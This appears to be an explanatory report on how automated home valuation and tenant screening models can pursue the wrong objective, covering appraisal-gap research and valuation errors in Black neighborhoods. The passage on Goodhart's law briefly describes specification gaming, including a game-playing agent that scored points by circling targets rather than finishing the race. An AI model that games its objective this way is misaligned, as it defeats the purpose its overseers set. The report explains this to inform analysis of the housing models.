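# Auditing automated home valuation and tenant screening models for specification failures

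## What do these models decide, and what is a specification failure?

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates a home's sale price from past sales and facts about the property and its location. A tenant screening model turns an applicant's credit records, court records and rental history into a report, a score or a recommendation for the landlord. Both replace or supplement a judgment that an appraiser or a landlord used to make alone.

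Either kind of model can run exactly as its developers wrote it and still serve the wrong goal. Someone has to turn "what this house is worth" or "will this person pay the rent" into a number that a computer can predict, and that number may not match the original goal. A specification failure, also called objective misspecification, is a gap between the goal people say a system serves and what they built, trained, tested or used it to do.

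### Who uses automated valuations

A mortgage lender needs to know that a house is worth enough to cover the loan if the borrower stops paying. Lenders traditionally send an appraiser to find out, which costs the buyer roughly $350 to $600. They generally do not use an automated valuation model (AVM) instead of an appraiser for a new purchase loan, according to *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Federal loan programs require an appraisal, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, require one for most loans.

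But those two companies also grant the main exception. Each runs its own AVM and offers the lender a waiver when a property and loan meet certain criteria, so the loan can close without an appraisal. In February 2026 waivers covered 19.9% of the purchase loans that Freddie Mac bought and 11.4% of Fannie Mae's, according to the Appraisal Institute (2026), the appraisers' trade body, which has an obvious interest in the subject. The Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae's $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) cites data showing that about half of refinances in which the borrower took no cash out used a waiver in March 2026. Across all loans the share was 28%, down from a peak of nearly 50% in 2021.

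These percentages apply only to loans that the two companies buy. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) put the two companies' share of purchase mortgages at 33% for 2018 to 2024. If that still holds, about 4% to 7% of all purchase mortgages now close with one of their waivers. The models are used on more loans than that because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also run them to check human appraisers' work.

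Outside lending, county assessors estimate the value of every home to divide up the property tax. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which only 16% of assessors' offices used AVMs, but warns that the survey is not representative. Many of the other offices used printed tables that assign a price to each extra bedroom or square foot, or comparable sales that staff picked by hand. Home search sites such as Zillow and Redfin show AVM estimates to the public, and nearly all buyers search online. Companies that buy homes from their owners for cash, such as Opendoor, use a model to help set the offer.

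Federal mortgage regulators define the term more narrowly. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains that their rule covers models that mortgage originators and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value a borrower's main home. The rule does not cover an assessor's model or a website's estimate.

### How a screening report reaches a landlord

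Tenant screening companies compile reports from records held by courts, credit bureaus and landlords. Much of this information reaches them through data brokers, as Colorado Springs Gazette columnist Flynn noted in summarizing work by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance. The companies then match records to the applicant, usually with software and without regular manual checks, according to Upturn's *Response to the FTC’s Request for Information on Tenant Screening*. They add employment and income information and send the report to the landlord. Some also use machine learning to produce a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation, as GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025) describes.

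The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* describes a tenant screening industry of hundreds of small firms and a few large ones. Most landlords, large and small, use these firms' reports. Shelterforce (2025) says the share could be as high as 90%, but that figure is uncertain and counts any screening technology, not just scores. Applicants typically pay for the report through an application fee.

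The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group critical of tenant screening, says landlords want to predict whether applicants will pay on time and whether they will endanger the property or the neighbors (CDT, 2023). CDIA's *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023), which gives the industry's view, adds that reports replace the landlord's gut feeling with reliable data and set criteria. The CFPB, however, described the reports' contents as "largely unvalidated information of uncertain accuracy or predictive value." The most relevant data, records of rent payments, are also scarce. They cover only 1.7% to 2.3% of renters, according to a CFPB figure cited in Orrick's *CFPB highlights tenant background check problems* (2022), so a company that wants to predict unpaid rent has to predict something else.

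### From the stated goal to the final use

Measurement in the social sciences offers a framework for this question. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, separate a construct, which people care about but cannot observe directly, from its operationalization, the observable quantity they use in its place. Their clearest example is a set of hospital models meant to find the patients who most needed extra care. The models predicted the cost of care. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so the models ranked them as less needy. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, watched a corporate data team make such choices over six months and described the result as "a chain of proxies."

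People who build and use housing models start with a stated goal, then choose a target, data, a loss function, a test, a decision threshold and a use. Any of these choices can depart from the goal.

The target is the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict. A screening company that wants to know who will pay the rent might pick eviction filings as its target. But a filing shows only that a landlord went to court, not that the tenant owed anything, and a tenant who fell months behind with a patient landlord has no filing at all. AVMs have a better target, since the price in an ordinary sale between strangers is close to what "market value" means. Smith and colleagues still drop foreclosure sales from their data because they assume that a forced sale does not reveal what a home is worth.

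Even a good target can mislead if past decisions shaped the data. Suppose a landlord demands a double deposit from applicants with thin credit files, and the deposit makes them less likely to default. Thin-file tenants will then look safe in the records, and a model trained on those records will recommend an ordinary deposit for people who were safe only with the double one. Zhang and Coston (2026) describe the general problem in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*. Let X be what the file contains, let T be 1 if the person got the special treatment (here, the double deposit) and 0 if not, let Y be the recorded outcome, and let Y(0) be the outcome without the treatment. Training on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under past practice, but the landlord needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without the treatment.

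A model trained only on untreated cases can predict outcomes without treatment if the file contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and if every kind of applicant sometimes went untreated. Under those conditions, E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]. Rejected applicants are a harder problem because they have no outcome to record. A landlord who always refuses people with an eviction record will never collect the data that could show the policy is mistaken. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

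The loss function is the formula that scores a model's errors during training. Suppose an assessor's model overestimates both a $100,000 house and a $1 million house by $50,000. A loss function that squares errors in dollars gives both errors the same penalty. Under a proportional tax, the owner of the $100,000 house pays 50% too much, while the other owner pays 5% too much. If the goal was to tax people in proportion to what they own, this loss function doesn't reflect it.

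Testing often cannot catch such problems, because a company that trains a score on eviction filings will probably test it on other eviction filings. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same process mislabels the training data and the test data, the accuracy figure measures only how well the model predicts the label. The solution is to compare the score with something outside the model, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss as predictive validity. In the hospital case, researchers compared predicted costs with patients' actual health. For a screening score, the natural comparison would be landlords' records of rent received.

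Suppose the score is perfect and gives each applicant's true probability of default, p. Someone still has to choose the threshold for rejecting applicants. Say a good tenancy earns the landlord $2,000 more than turning the applicant away, and a default costs $6,000. Accepting an applicant pays off on average when (1 − p) × 2,000 is greater than p × 6,000, or when p is below 25%. A landlord who leaves the threshold at 10% turns away applicants between 10% and 25% and loses the profit they would have brought in on average.

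The last link is how people use the model's output. A score that tracks how people handle their own debts may be of little use for judging an applicant whose housing voucher pays much of the rent. The plaintiffs in Louis v. SafeRent alleged roughly this. Users can also treat a recommendation as the decision when it was only supposed to inform one. Upturn warns that an eligibility verdict can "overshadow" the records behind it.

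### Bugs, wrong records and intentional discrimination

A coding bug makes a program do something its developers did not intend. If a data import drops a digit and records a house of 1,850 square feet as 185, the valuation will be absurd, and fixing the import will fix it. In a specification failure, the code does what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system sometimes counted two monthly paychecks as one month's income because both fell within its one-month assessment window. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a bad measurement assumption rather than a bug, because the window worked as specified.

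Wrong records about individuals are the most familiar complaint against tenant screening. GAO reports that the CFPB received about 26,700 screening complaints between January 2019 and September 2022, of which some 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. When an applicant loses an apartment over a stranger's eviction, correcting the file is the right remedy. But even if a company corrected every file, its score would still predict eviction filings rather than unpaid rent. The two problems overlap when errors are more common in one group's records than in another's. A model trained on those records reproduces the pattern for everyone in the group, including people whose own files are accurate.

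Intentional discrimination differs from specification failure in that the harm is the goal. In 1966, after Black residents of Edwards, Mississippi, organized boycotts and pickets, the local assessor raised the assessed values of Black-owned homes by ten times as much as those of white-owned homes, with the largest increases for boycott participants and organizers. Smith and colleagues, who recount the episode, attribute most of today's overassessment of cheaper homes to sparse data and simple models. An auditor cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the harm was intended. A neutral-looking target does not rule out intent either, because, as Passi and Barocas note, someone can choose a target because it stands in for race.

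### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

AI safety researchers study a similar problem in systems trained to maximize a numerical reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification as a proxy reward that ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. That definition suits a screening score, which is meant to rank people, but it is too narrow for valuation. A model that overvalues every cheap home by 20% and values every expensive home correctly can still rank all the homes correctly, yet the owners of the cheap homes would overpay their property taxes.

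Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes how Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four variants. In the causal variant, acting on a measure changes what it measures. Something similar can happen with home valuations. One study that GAO reviewed found that higher Zillow estimates led to higher listing prices and generally to higher sale prices. To the extent that an estimate moves the price, a close match between the two is weaker evidence that the estimate was right. A company that runs a platform publishing such estimates told GAO that appraisals and tax assessments carry similar risks, which seems fair.

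In specification gaming, a system finds a way to meet its stated objective while defeating the objective's purpose. In OpenAI's 2016 example, a program playing a boat-racing game earned more points by circling through the same targets than by finishing the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that when a proxy omits part of the goal, strong optimization will give up a great deal of the omitted part for a small gain on the proxy.

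Most housing failures don't involve such an exploit. An eviction filing would be a poor proxy for unpaid rent even if a clerk counted the filings by hand. People usually chose the poor proxy because it was the data they had, and they often knew it was poor. Passi and Barocas observed a team at a company that sold car dealers the names of buyers with bad credit. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of those names, which came to mean the chance that a dealer would finance the buyer. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team switched to predicting whether a buyer's credit score was above 500, though the company had that information for only about a tenth of the names. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar choices when they interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The data scientists weighed validity against simplicity,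 cost and how easy a target was to predict, and switched targets when one proved unworkable.

Language models are starting to make these choices too. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, in settings where past decisions had shaped the outcomes. When the prompt gave no hint of this problem, the newer models handled it correctly in 78% of employment responses, but only 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the models followed it 99% to 100% of the time. In 57% of the newer models' unprompted child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it.

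## What do appraisal-gap studies show, and what can they not show?

Most research on race and home valuation is about human appraisers, not AVMs. It is still relevant to AVMs because some developers build them from appraisal records, and some researchers then use those AVMs to judge appraisers. Much of this research measures the appraisal gap, which is a difference between groups or neighborhoods in how often, or how far, appraisals fall below the agreed sale price.

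### Appraisers usually confirm the price

After a buyer and a seller agree on a price, the lender orders an appraisal to get an independent estimate of the home's value. The lender bases the loan on the lower of the two figures, so an appraisal above the price changes almost nothing. If a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 with 20% down and the appraiser values the home at $285,000, the lender will offer $228,000 instead of $240,000. The buyer then has to find another $12,000, negotiate a lower price or give up the house.

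Appraisers almost always know the contract price before they report a value, because professional standards require it. In *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (2024), Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, examined 7.5 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2019. The data came from the agency's Uniform Appraisal Dataset, which records the appraisals that lenders submit to the two companies. Only 8.3% of the appraisals were below the contract price, while 63.1% were above it and 28.6% matched it exactly, which independent estimates would rarely do.

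*Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) uses homes that Fannie Mae owned after foreclosure to study what appraisers would have reported without seeing the contract price. Fannie Mae had each home appraised before putting it on the market, when there was no contract price. Once a buyer had agreed to a price and applied for a mortgage, the lender ordered another appraisal from someone who did see the price. The researchers compared 8,533 pairs in which the two appraisals were within six months of each other and the home had not been altered in between.

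Only 3.0% of the blind appraisals matched the eventual contract price exactly, compared with 19.2% of the informed ones. The informed appraisals were 4.2% higher on average, after adjusting for local price changes. In the published version of the study, Eriksen and colleagues found that informed appraisers were more than twice as likely as blind ones to reach at least the contract price.

How appraisers reached their values can also be traced in the records. An appraiser picks recent sales of similar homes ("comparables"), adjusts each sale price for differences from the home in question, and then weights the adjusted prices to reach one value. The average adjusted comparable was above the contract price 44.1% of the time for blind appraisers and 82.2% of the time for informed ones. Informed appraisers nearly always gave extra weight to the more expensive comparables when a plain average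 fell short of the contract price, but rarely did so when the average already reached it. A later paper, *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2019), estimates that this weighting lifted an additional 23% of appraisals to the contract price or above. Appraisers were also more likely to bias their values when they often worked with the loan officer or real estate broker involved.

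The one-sided weighting makes confirmation a better explanation than scrupulous appraisal. An agreed price is good evidence of what a home is worth, so a scrupulous appraiser might move toward it, but would move down about as readily as up. The 4.2% figure may not apply to ordinary sales, because foreclosed homes are unusual and the blind appraisers were working for a seller rather than a lender. The one-sided weighting probably does apply, since Eriksen and colleagues also found it in 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals.

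Lenders say they want an independent value, but in practice appraisers look for support for a price they already have. This is a specification failure that doesn't involve software. It also means that a low appraisal is one where the appraiser declined to confirm the price. A neighborhood with many low appraisals may have appraisers who undervalue its homes, buyers who agree to pay too much, or appraisers who are less willing to confirm the price.

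A low appraisal can help the buyer renegotiate, but it can also lead the lender to deny the loan. *Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022) cites Fannie Mae research that found more than half of buyers renegotiated after a low appraisal, and up to 80% did when the shortfall was large. *Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024) matched appraisals to mortgage applications and found that a low appraisal raised the chance of denial by 4.2 percentage points, compared with an overall denial rate of 4.0%. The increase was 1.7 points larger for Black applicants than for similar white applicants, and 0.8 points larger for Latino applicants.

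### Low appraisals in Black and Latino neighborhoods

Freddie Mac (2021) compared 12 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2020 with their contract prices. Appraisals fell below the contract price for 12.5% of homes in Black census tracts and 7.4% in white tracts. The figure for Latino tracts was 15.4%, according to The Real Deal's *Freddie Mac study of 12 million appraisals shows racial disparity* (2021). A large portion of the appraisers who worked in both minority and white tracts had a statistically significant gap of their own, so a few bad appraisers could not account for the difference. Freddie Mac also tested the distance to comparables, the spread of their prices and overpayment by minority buyers as explanations, and found that they accounted for only a modest part of the gap.

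Freddie Mac compared appraisals by neighborhood, but the headline of NHPR's *Black And Latino Homeowners Are About Twice As Likely As Whites* (2021) presented the result as a finding about homeowners. A white buyer's low appraisal in a Black tract counts toward the 12.5% figure for Black tracts, and the homeowner in a purchase is the seller, whose race the comparison does not include.

In 2022 Freddie Mac repeated the analysis with controls for the property, the neighborhood and the local market. The gap fell to 2.4 percentage points for Black tracts and 2.9 for Latino tracts, according to Jackson, an economist at the OCC, a federal bank regulator. Jackson found a similar drop in a separate sample, and so did Grodzicki and colleagues in theirs.

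| Study | Neighborhoods compared | Gap in low appraisals, no controls | Gap with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac | Black and white tracts | 5.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Freddie Mac | Latino and white tracts | 8.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Jackson | Majority-minority and majority-white tracts | more than 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Grodzicki and colleagues | Tracts that are 50% Black and 0% Black | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |

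Controls remove half or more of the raw gap, but some of it remains in every study. The meaning of the remaining gap depends on what the researchers controlled for. Grodzicki and colleagues found that about half of their 64% reduction came from neighborhood characteristics such as income, education, homeownership and air quality. Another 29% of the reduction came from which appraiser did the work, because appraisers who tend to go low everywhere do more of their work in Black neighborhoods. Controlling for the appraiser is right for testing whether appraisers treat neighborhoods differently, but wrong for measuring what buyers in those neighborhoods face, since they still get the stricter appraisers.

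Grodzicki and colleagues tried to get closer to the effect of race by using each tract's racial makeup in 1970 to predict its makeup today, and then using only the predicted part. Unmeasured recent changes in a neighborhood should not affect the result if they are unrelated to who lived there in 1970. With this method, they estimated that going from 0% to 50% Black raises the rate of low appraisals by 1.1 percentage points, or about 13%. Assuming that recent changes are unrelated to the 1970 makeup is a strong assumption, because disinvestment can last as long as segregation. If a tract that was Black in 1970 has had worse public services ever since, the method will attribute some of the effect of those services to race.

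The most informative result is that the effect mostly disappeared when an appraiser had worked in the neighborhood before, or when other appraisers had recently valued many homes there. General experience made little difference. This suggests that appraisers with little local information use a neighborhood's racial makeup as a stand-in for it, which economists call statistical discrimination. The law also forbids this, but it may need a different remedy, which is to send an appraiser who knows the area.

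Comparisons between individual buyers are even more sensitive to the choice of controls. Jackson found that Black, Latino and Asian buyers were more likely than white buyers of similar homes in the same county to get a low appraisal. When he compared buyers within the same census tract, the Black, Latino and Asian buyers were less likely to get one. According to the mortgage trade publication MReport, Tobias Peter and Edward Pinto of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, found little or no difference between groups in the same area when they used FHFA's public file of individual appraisals.

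Within-tract comparisons are a good test of whether appraisers treat a Black buyer worse than a white buyer on the same street, but they cannot detect bias against the tract as a whole. If appraisers undervalued every home in a Black tract by 5%, the bias would affect all of the tract's buyers equally and the comparison would not reveal it. Jackson similarly warns that controls for location may absorb local differences in prejudice.

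Peter and Pinto think that inexperienced buyers, bidding frenzies and seller concessions explain most low appraisals. A concession is money that the seller gives back to the buyer, often for closing costs. If a seller writes $309,000 into the contract and returns $9,000, an appraisal of $300,000 looks low but is right. This is a reasonable objection to the raw figures, but Jackson subtracted concessions from the price and controlled for each tract's share of government-insured FHA loans, which Peter and Pinto had proposed as a sign of inexperienced buyers. The 1.7-point gap in the table remained after these adjustments.

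### Refinances and the circular yardstick

When a homeowner refinances, replacing an old mortgage with a new one, there is no sale and so no contract price for the appraiser to confirm. The appraiser also usually meets the owner, whereas in a purchase the appraiser may never meet the buyer or learn the buyer's race. If individual prejudice affects appraisals, refinances are the natural place to look for it.

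Refinances, however, have no sale price, so researchers need another benchmark. Williamson and Palim, two Fannie Mae executives, compared 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with estimates from two of the company's AVMs. In majority-white neighborhoods, the median appraisal was 0.58% below the main model's estimate for Black owners' homes and 0.42% above it for white owners' homes. In majority-Black neighborhoods, the medians were 0.25% below for Black owners and 1.84% above for white owners.

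The racial difference was larger among high appraisals than in the averages. Appraisals were at least 10% above the model's estimate for 23% of white owners in majority-Black neighborhoods, but only 13% of Black owners there. Low appraisals showed almost no racial pattern, with between 12% and 14% of every group appraised at least 10% below the model's estimate. If these numbers reflect bias, it was mostly in generous appraisals for white owners.

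Williamson and Palim call the AVMs "neutral benchmarks." But Fannie Mae built them from its own database of more than 54 million appraisals. Let V be a home's true value, and suppose that appraisers undervalue it by an amount b. A model built from their work copies some share k of that error. The study then measures

appraisal − model = (V − b) − (V − kb) = −(1 − k)b.

If appraisers undervalue a group's homes by 5% and the model copies four-fifths of the error, the study will find a gap of 1%, or no gap if the model copies all of it. The database also holds the sale prices of comparables, which should limit the copying, although those prices can also include a neighborhood discount.

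Comparing Black and white owners in the same kind of neighborhood removes part of this problem, because an error that affects every home there cancels out. But errors that affect only some homes remain. Suppose white newcomers to a Black neighborhood are more likely to have renovated, and the appraiser sees a new kitchen that the model has no data on. The appraisal will then be higher than the model's estimate for a legitimate reason. Williamson and Palim themselves suggest gentrification as a possible explanation. The gap also depends on which model is used. When they switched to their other AVM, the median gap for white owners in majority-Black neighborhoods fell from 1.84% above the model's estimate to 0.63% above.

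Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*, used a different company's AVM and tried to correct it. Their data cover more than 220,000 refinances by New Century, a subprime lender, between 2000 and 2007. They compared each appraisal with the AVM estimate, controlling for ZIP code, year, property type and individual appraiser. The ratio of appraisal to AVM estimate was 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for white owners, and 0.7 points lower for Latino owners.

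They then compared the AVM's estimates with actual sale prices. It valued homes bought by Black buyers at about 2% below the price paid. After they corrected for this, the appraisal gap grew to 3.6 points for Black owners and 2 points for Latino owners. It makes sense that the gap grew for Black owners, because comparing appraisals with an AVM that undervalues their homes hides some of the undervaluation by appraisers. The size of the increase is less certain. The AVM had not undervalued Latino buyers' homes, yet the Latino gap nearly tripled, so the correction must have changed something else. The correction also assumes that the price a buyer paid was the home's true value, but if Black buyers overpaid, the AVM may have been right.

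Ambrose and colleagues also inferred each appraiser's race from the names in the New Century files. Compared with white owners who had white appraisers, Black owners received values 0.8 points lower from white appraisers and 0.6 points lower from Black appraisers. The difference between 0.8 and 0.6 is well within chance. Latino owners did no better with Latino appraisers. This is evidence that prejudiced white appraisers do not cause the whole gap, and it suggests that hiring more minority appraisers would not close it. A shared method, shared training or an error in the AVM could produce this pattern. The researchers found no systematic racial bias on purchase loans, where there was a price to confirm.

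These averages are all far smaller than the discounts in press accounts, in which Black owners removed family photos, had a white friend stand in for them and got a far higher second appraisal. Ambrose and colleagues put those discounts at about 25%. A small average can still include a few discounts that large. The researchers also looked for signs of repeat appraisals in the fees that owners paid and found none, but fees are only a rough guide to how many appraisals an owner ordered.

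Courts deal with those individual cases and can examine the comparables behind a single appraisal, which a national average does not show. The Justice Department sued Rocket Mortgage during the Biden administration, alleging that an appraiser undervalued a Black homeowner's property in a refinance and that Rocket canceled the application after the owner complained. *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case* (Martinez, 2026) reports that both sides told the court in August 2026 that they were willing to discuss a settlement, but that no deal appeared imminent. A settlement would leave the allegation unproven, and even a verdict would not show how common such cases are.

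### Why are prices lower in Black neighborhoods?

Other researchers study the sale prices themselves. Even if appraisers and AVMs matched every sale price, homes in Black neighborhoods could still sell for less than similar homes elsewhere.

In a 2018 Brookings Institution study, Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger found that homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were valued 23% lower, or about $48,000 less per home, than homes in neighborhoods with no Black residents (Route Fifty, *Racial Bias Continues to Limit Black Homeowners’ Wealth, Upward Economic Mobility*, 2018). They adjusted for home quality and local amenities, but their data were list prices and owners' own estimates of value, not appraisals. The sociologists Junia Howell and Elizabeth Korver-Glenn also found lower values in minority neighborhoods. Researchers in this group partly blame the comparables method,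 because an appraiser who relies on a neighborhood's past sales carries any old discount into the new value.

Pinto and Peter reran the Brookings analysis with more controls. When they added the credit scores of borrowers in each neighborhood, the 23% gap fell to 0.3%, according to American Banker's *In Debate Over Appraisal Bias, Rival Researchers Clash Over Key Data* (2023). They concluded that socioeconomic status, not race, drives the difference. In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2022), Peter made the same criticism of Howell and Korver-Glenn.

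The original Brookings researchers replied in *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* that controlling for residents' income and education lowered their estimate only from 23% to 22%. Other AEI estimates, of 16% and 9%, came from comparing middle-class neighborhoods and leaving out poor Black and rich white ones. The Brookings researchers also asked whether the status argument meant that buyers pay less because they don't want poor neighbors, or that status stands in for something else about the place.

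Both sides are fitting roughly the same equation:

price = a + β × (Black share of residents) + γ × (controls) + error.

The dispute is over whether to control for credit scores. Leaving them out assumes that they add no information about the homes or the neighborhood beyond what the other controls capture. This is doubtful, because people with better credit can afford better upkeep and may choose places with advantages that no dataset records. Including them assumes that low home values did not help cause the low scores, which is also doubtful. A family whose home has gained little value has less to borrow against when someone loses a job, and is more likely to miss a payment. To the extent that this happens, controlling for credit scores removes part of the effect that the researchers set out to measure.

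Race could therefore still be a cause despite the 0.3% estimate, and the 23% estimate can't be treated as a measure of prejudice. The true figure could be well inside that range, and neither regression can determine it. Even if it were the full 23%, we could infer little about appraisers from it. *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes* (Rothwell and Perry, 2022) added federal appraisal data and still found that homes in Black neighborhoods sold at a discount of 21% to 23%, but appraisal bias explained only a fraction of that discount.

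Because of the price gap, the right target for a valuation model depends on how the valuation will be used. A lender who wants to know what a home would fetch if the borrower defaulted needs the expected sale price, including any racial discount. Estimating what the home would be worth without the discount requires a different target. A model trained on sale prices will reproduce the discount, and testing it against more sale prices will make it look accurate.

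### Did scrutiny narrow the gap after 2020?

In June 2021 the Biden administration set up a task force on appraisal bias, known as PAVE, with 13 federal agencies and offices. PAVE published an action plan in March 2022, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency began releasing summary statistics from its appraisal dataset. The Trump administration has since reversed much of this. The Department of Housing and Urban Development disbanded PAVE in 2025 and later canceled a fair-housing settlement with the Appraisal Foundation, which writes appraisers' professional standards.

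In *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever* (2026), Goldstein, a housing consultant, and Squires, a sociologist, argue that the scrutiny had been working. In FHFA's figures, appraisals below the sale price were more common in minority areas, and appraisals above it were more common in white areas. Both became much less frequent after a turning point in 2020 and 2021. Goldstein and Squires found the same pattern in Atlanta and many other cities, and they attribute the decline to public attention and federal pressure.

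The timing fits only loosely. PAVE didn't exist in 2020 and had no action plan until 2022, so press coverage would have to explain the start of the change. The housing market changed just as sharply in those years. In a bidding war, contract prices rise above the older sales that appraisers use as comparables, so more appraisals come in low. When bidding wars subside, low appraisals become rarer even if appraisers behave the same way. If bidding wars were more intense in minority neighborhoods, the racial gap would also shrink as they subsided. Finding the pattern in many cities does not rule this out, because the boom was national.

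Appraisal waivers peaked in 2021, so the homes that still needed an appraisal may also have differed from those in earlier years. During the pandemic, appraisers valued many homes without visiting them. Grodzicki and colleagues ended their study in 2019 to avoid these disruptions.

Another reason to doubt that the decline is progress is that appraisals may have become less independent. If the shares below and above the contract price both fell, the share exactly equal to it must have risen. Appraisers under scrutiny might have become more accurate, but they might also have learned that matching the contract price is safest, which would also narrow the racial gap.

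The evidence on price confirmation contradicts Goldstein and Squires's claim that, without racial bias, differences between appraisals and prices should be "random and small." Most appraisals exceed the price even where race plays no part. A better test of their claim would compare minority and white tracts in the same city and month, with similar price growth, before and after 2021. If the gap narrowed as much in cities where the market stayed hot as in cities where it cooled, scrutiny would be the more likely cause.

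FHFA has not released annual figures past 2023, so the public series cannot show whether the gap widened again after PAVE ended. A housing law that took effect in July 2026 requires a study of whether the government should collect and publish appraisal data.

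## Are automated valuations less accurate in Black neighborhoods?

Critics of AVMs make three claims about Black neighborhoods that are easy to confuse. The first is that the models make larger errors there. The second is that the models tend to estimate less than homes there sell for. The third is that if discrimination has lowered sale prices, even an estimate that matches the sale price is too low.

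Any of these can be true without the others. In the made-up table below, every home sells for $200,000, and a model values two homes in each neighborhood.

| Neighborhood | Model's estimates | Average size of error | Average error, counting direction | Price without discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $190,000 and $210,000 | 5% | 0% | $200,000 |
| B | $160,000 and $240,000 | 20% | 0% | $200,000 |
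| C | $190,000 and $190,000 | 5% | −5% | $200,000 |
| D | $200,000 and $200,000 | 0% | 0% | $250,000 |

The errors in B are four times as large as those in A, but they cancel out. The errors in C are no larger than those in A, but every valuation is too low. In D the model matches every sale price, so comparing its valuations with sale prices would show no error, even though discrimination has lowered each home's price by $50,000.

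Large errors do harm even when they average to zero. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. If their standard deviation is 10% of the price, the model undervalues about 16% of homes by 10% or more. If it is 20%, that share rises to about 31%. The model overvalues just as many homes, but that doesn't help a seller whose buyer can't get a large enough loan because the home was undervalued.

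### The Urban Institute studies

*How Automated Valuation Models Can Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Strochak, Zhu and Young, Urban Institute, 2020) compared automated valuations with sale prices in majority-Black and majority-white census tracts around Atlanta, Memphis and Washington. Although the average error in dollars was smaller in the majority-Black tracts, it was larger as a percentage of the sale price. The percentage error was about twice as large, according to *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023).

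Part of the gap in percentage error arises because the same error in dollars is a larger percentage of a cheaper home's price, as DS News noted. Percentages are still the better measure for a mortgage, because lenders limit a loan to a share of the home's value. After the researchers controlled for differences in the properties, neighborhood conditions and turnover, a tract's majority race still helped predict the percentage error.

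The 2020 study found no systematic evidence that AVMs undervalued homes in either kind of neighborhood, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert*. The same team later restated its result on the direction of the errors in *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022). Yet *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) cites the 2020 study as showing that AVMs "systematically undervalue" homes in Black-majority neighborhoods. The mistake is understandable, because the study also warned that a low estimate can lead to a canceled sale, as MReport noted.

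Ambrose and colleagues provide better evidence for the second claim. Their AVM valued homes bought by Black buyers at about 2% below the price paid. However, they used a different model, tested it on much older loans, and compared buyers rather than neighborhoods.

The Urban Institute's 2022 follow-up in Atlanta and Memphis added data on each property's condition. Even after controlling for condition, the automated valuations' percentage error was up to 5 points higher in majority-Black neighborhoods, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. Pinto and Peter (2022), in *A Response to the Recommendations of the PAVE Working Group*, give the gap as 3.5 points for homes with the same characteristics. They object that the Urban Institute did not name the valuation model and that the condition ratings covered only the outside of each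 house.

*To Err Is Automated* (Neal, Perry and Zhu) reports the largest errors. It matches 2018 home sales in Atlanta to the "redlining" maps that a federal agency drew in the 1930s to grade neighborhoods for lending risk. The AVM's error was 12.5% in majority-white neighborhoods, 31.1% in majority-Black neighborhoods and 43.1% in majority-Black neighborhoods with a history of redlining. With other factors held constant, redlining added 5.7 percentage points to the error, or $8,453 on a home that sold for $148,296.

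Errors this large may be partly due to how percentage errors are calculated. A model can't undervalue a home by more than 100%, but if an investor buys a derelict house for $30,000 and the model values it at $120,000, the error is 300%. A few such overvaluations can greatly raise a neighborhood's average error. Neal and colleagues also estimate that prices in majority-Black neighborhoods were 64.2% lower, all else equal. That is nearly three times the national discount of 23% that Brookings found, so either Atlanta is extreme or the controls left out many of the differences between the houses. If the AVM left out the same differences, that would help explain its errors.

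### What the companies found

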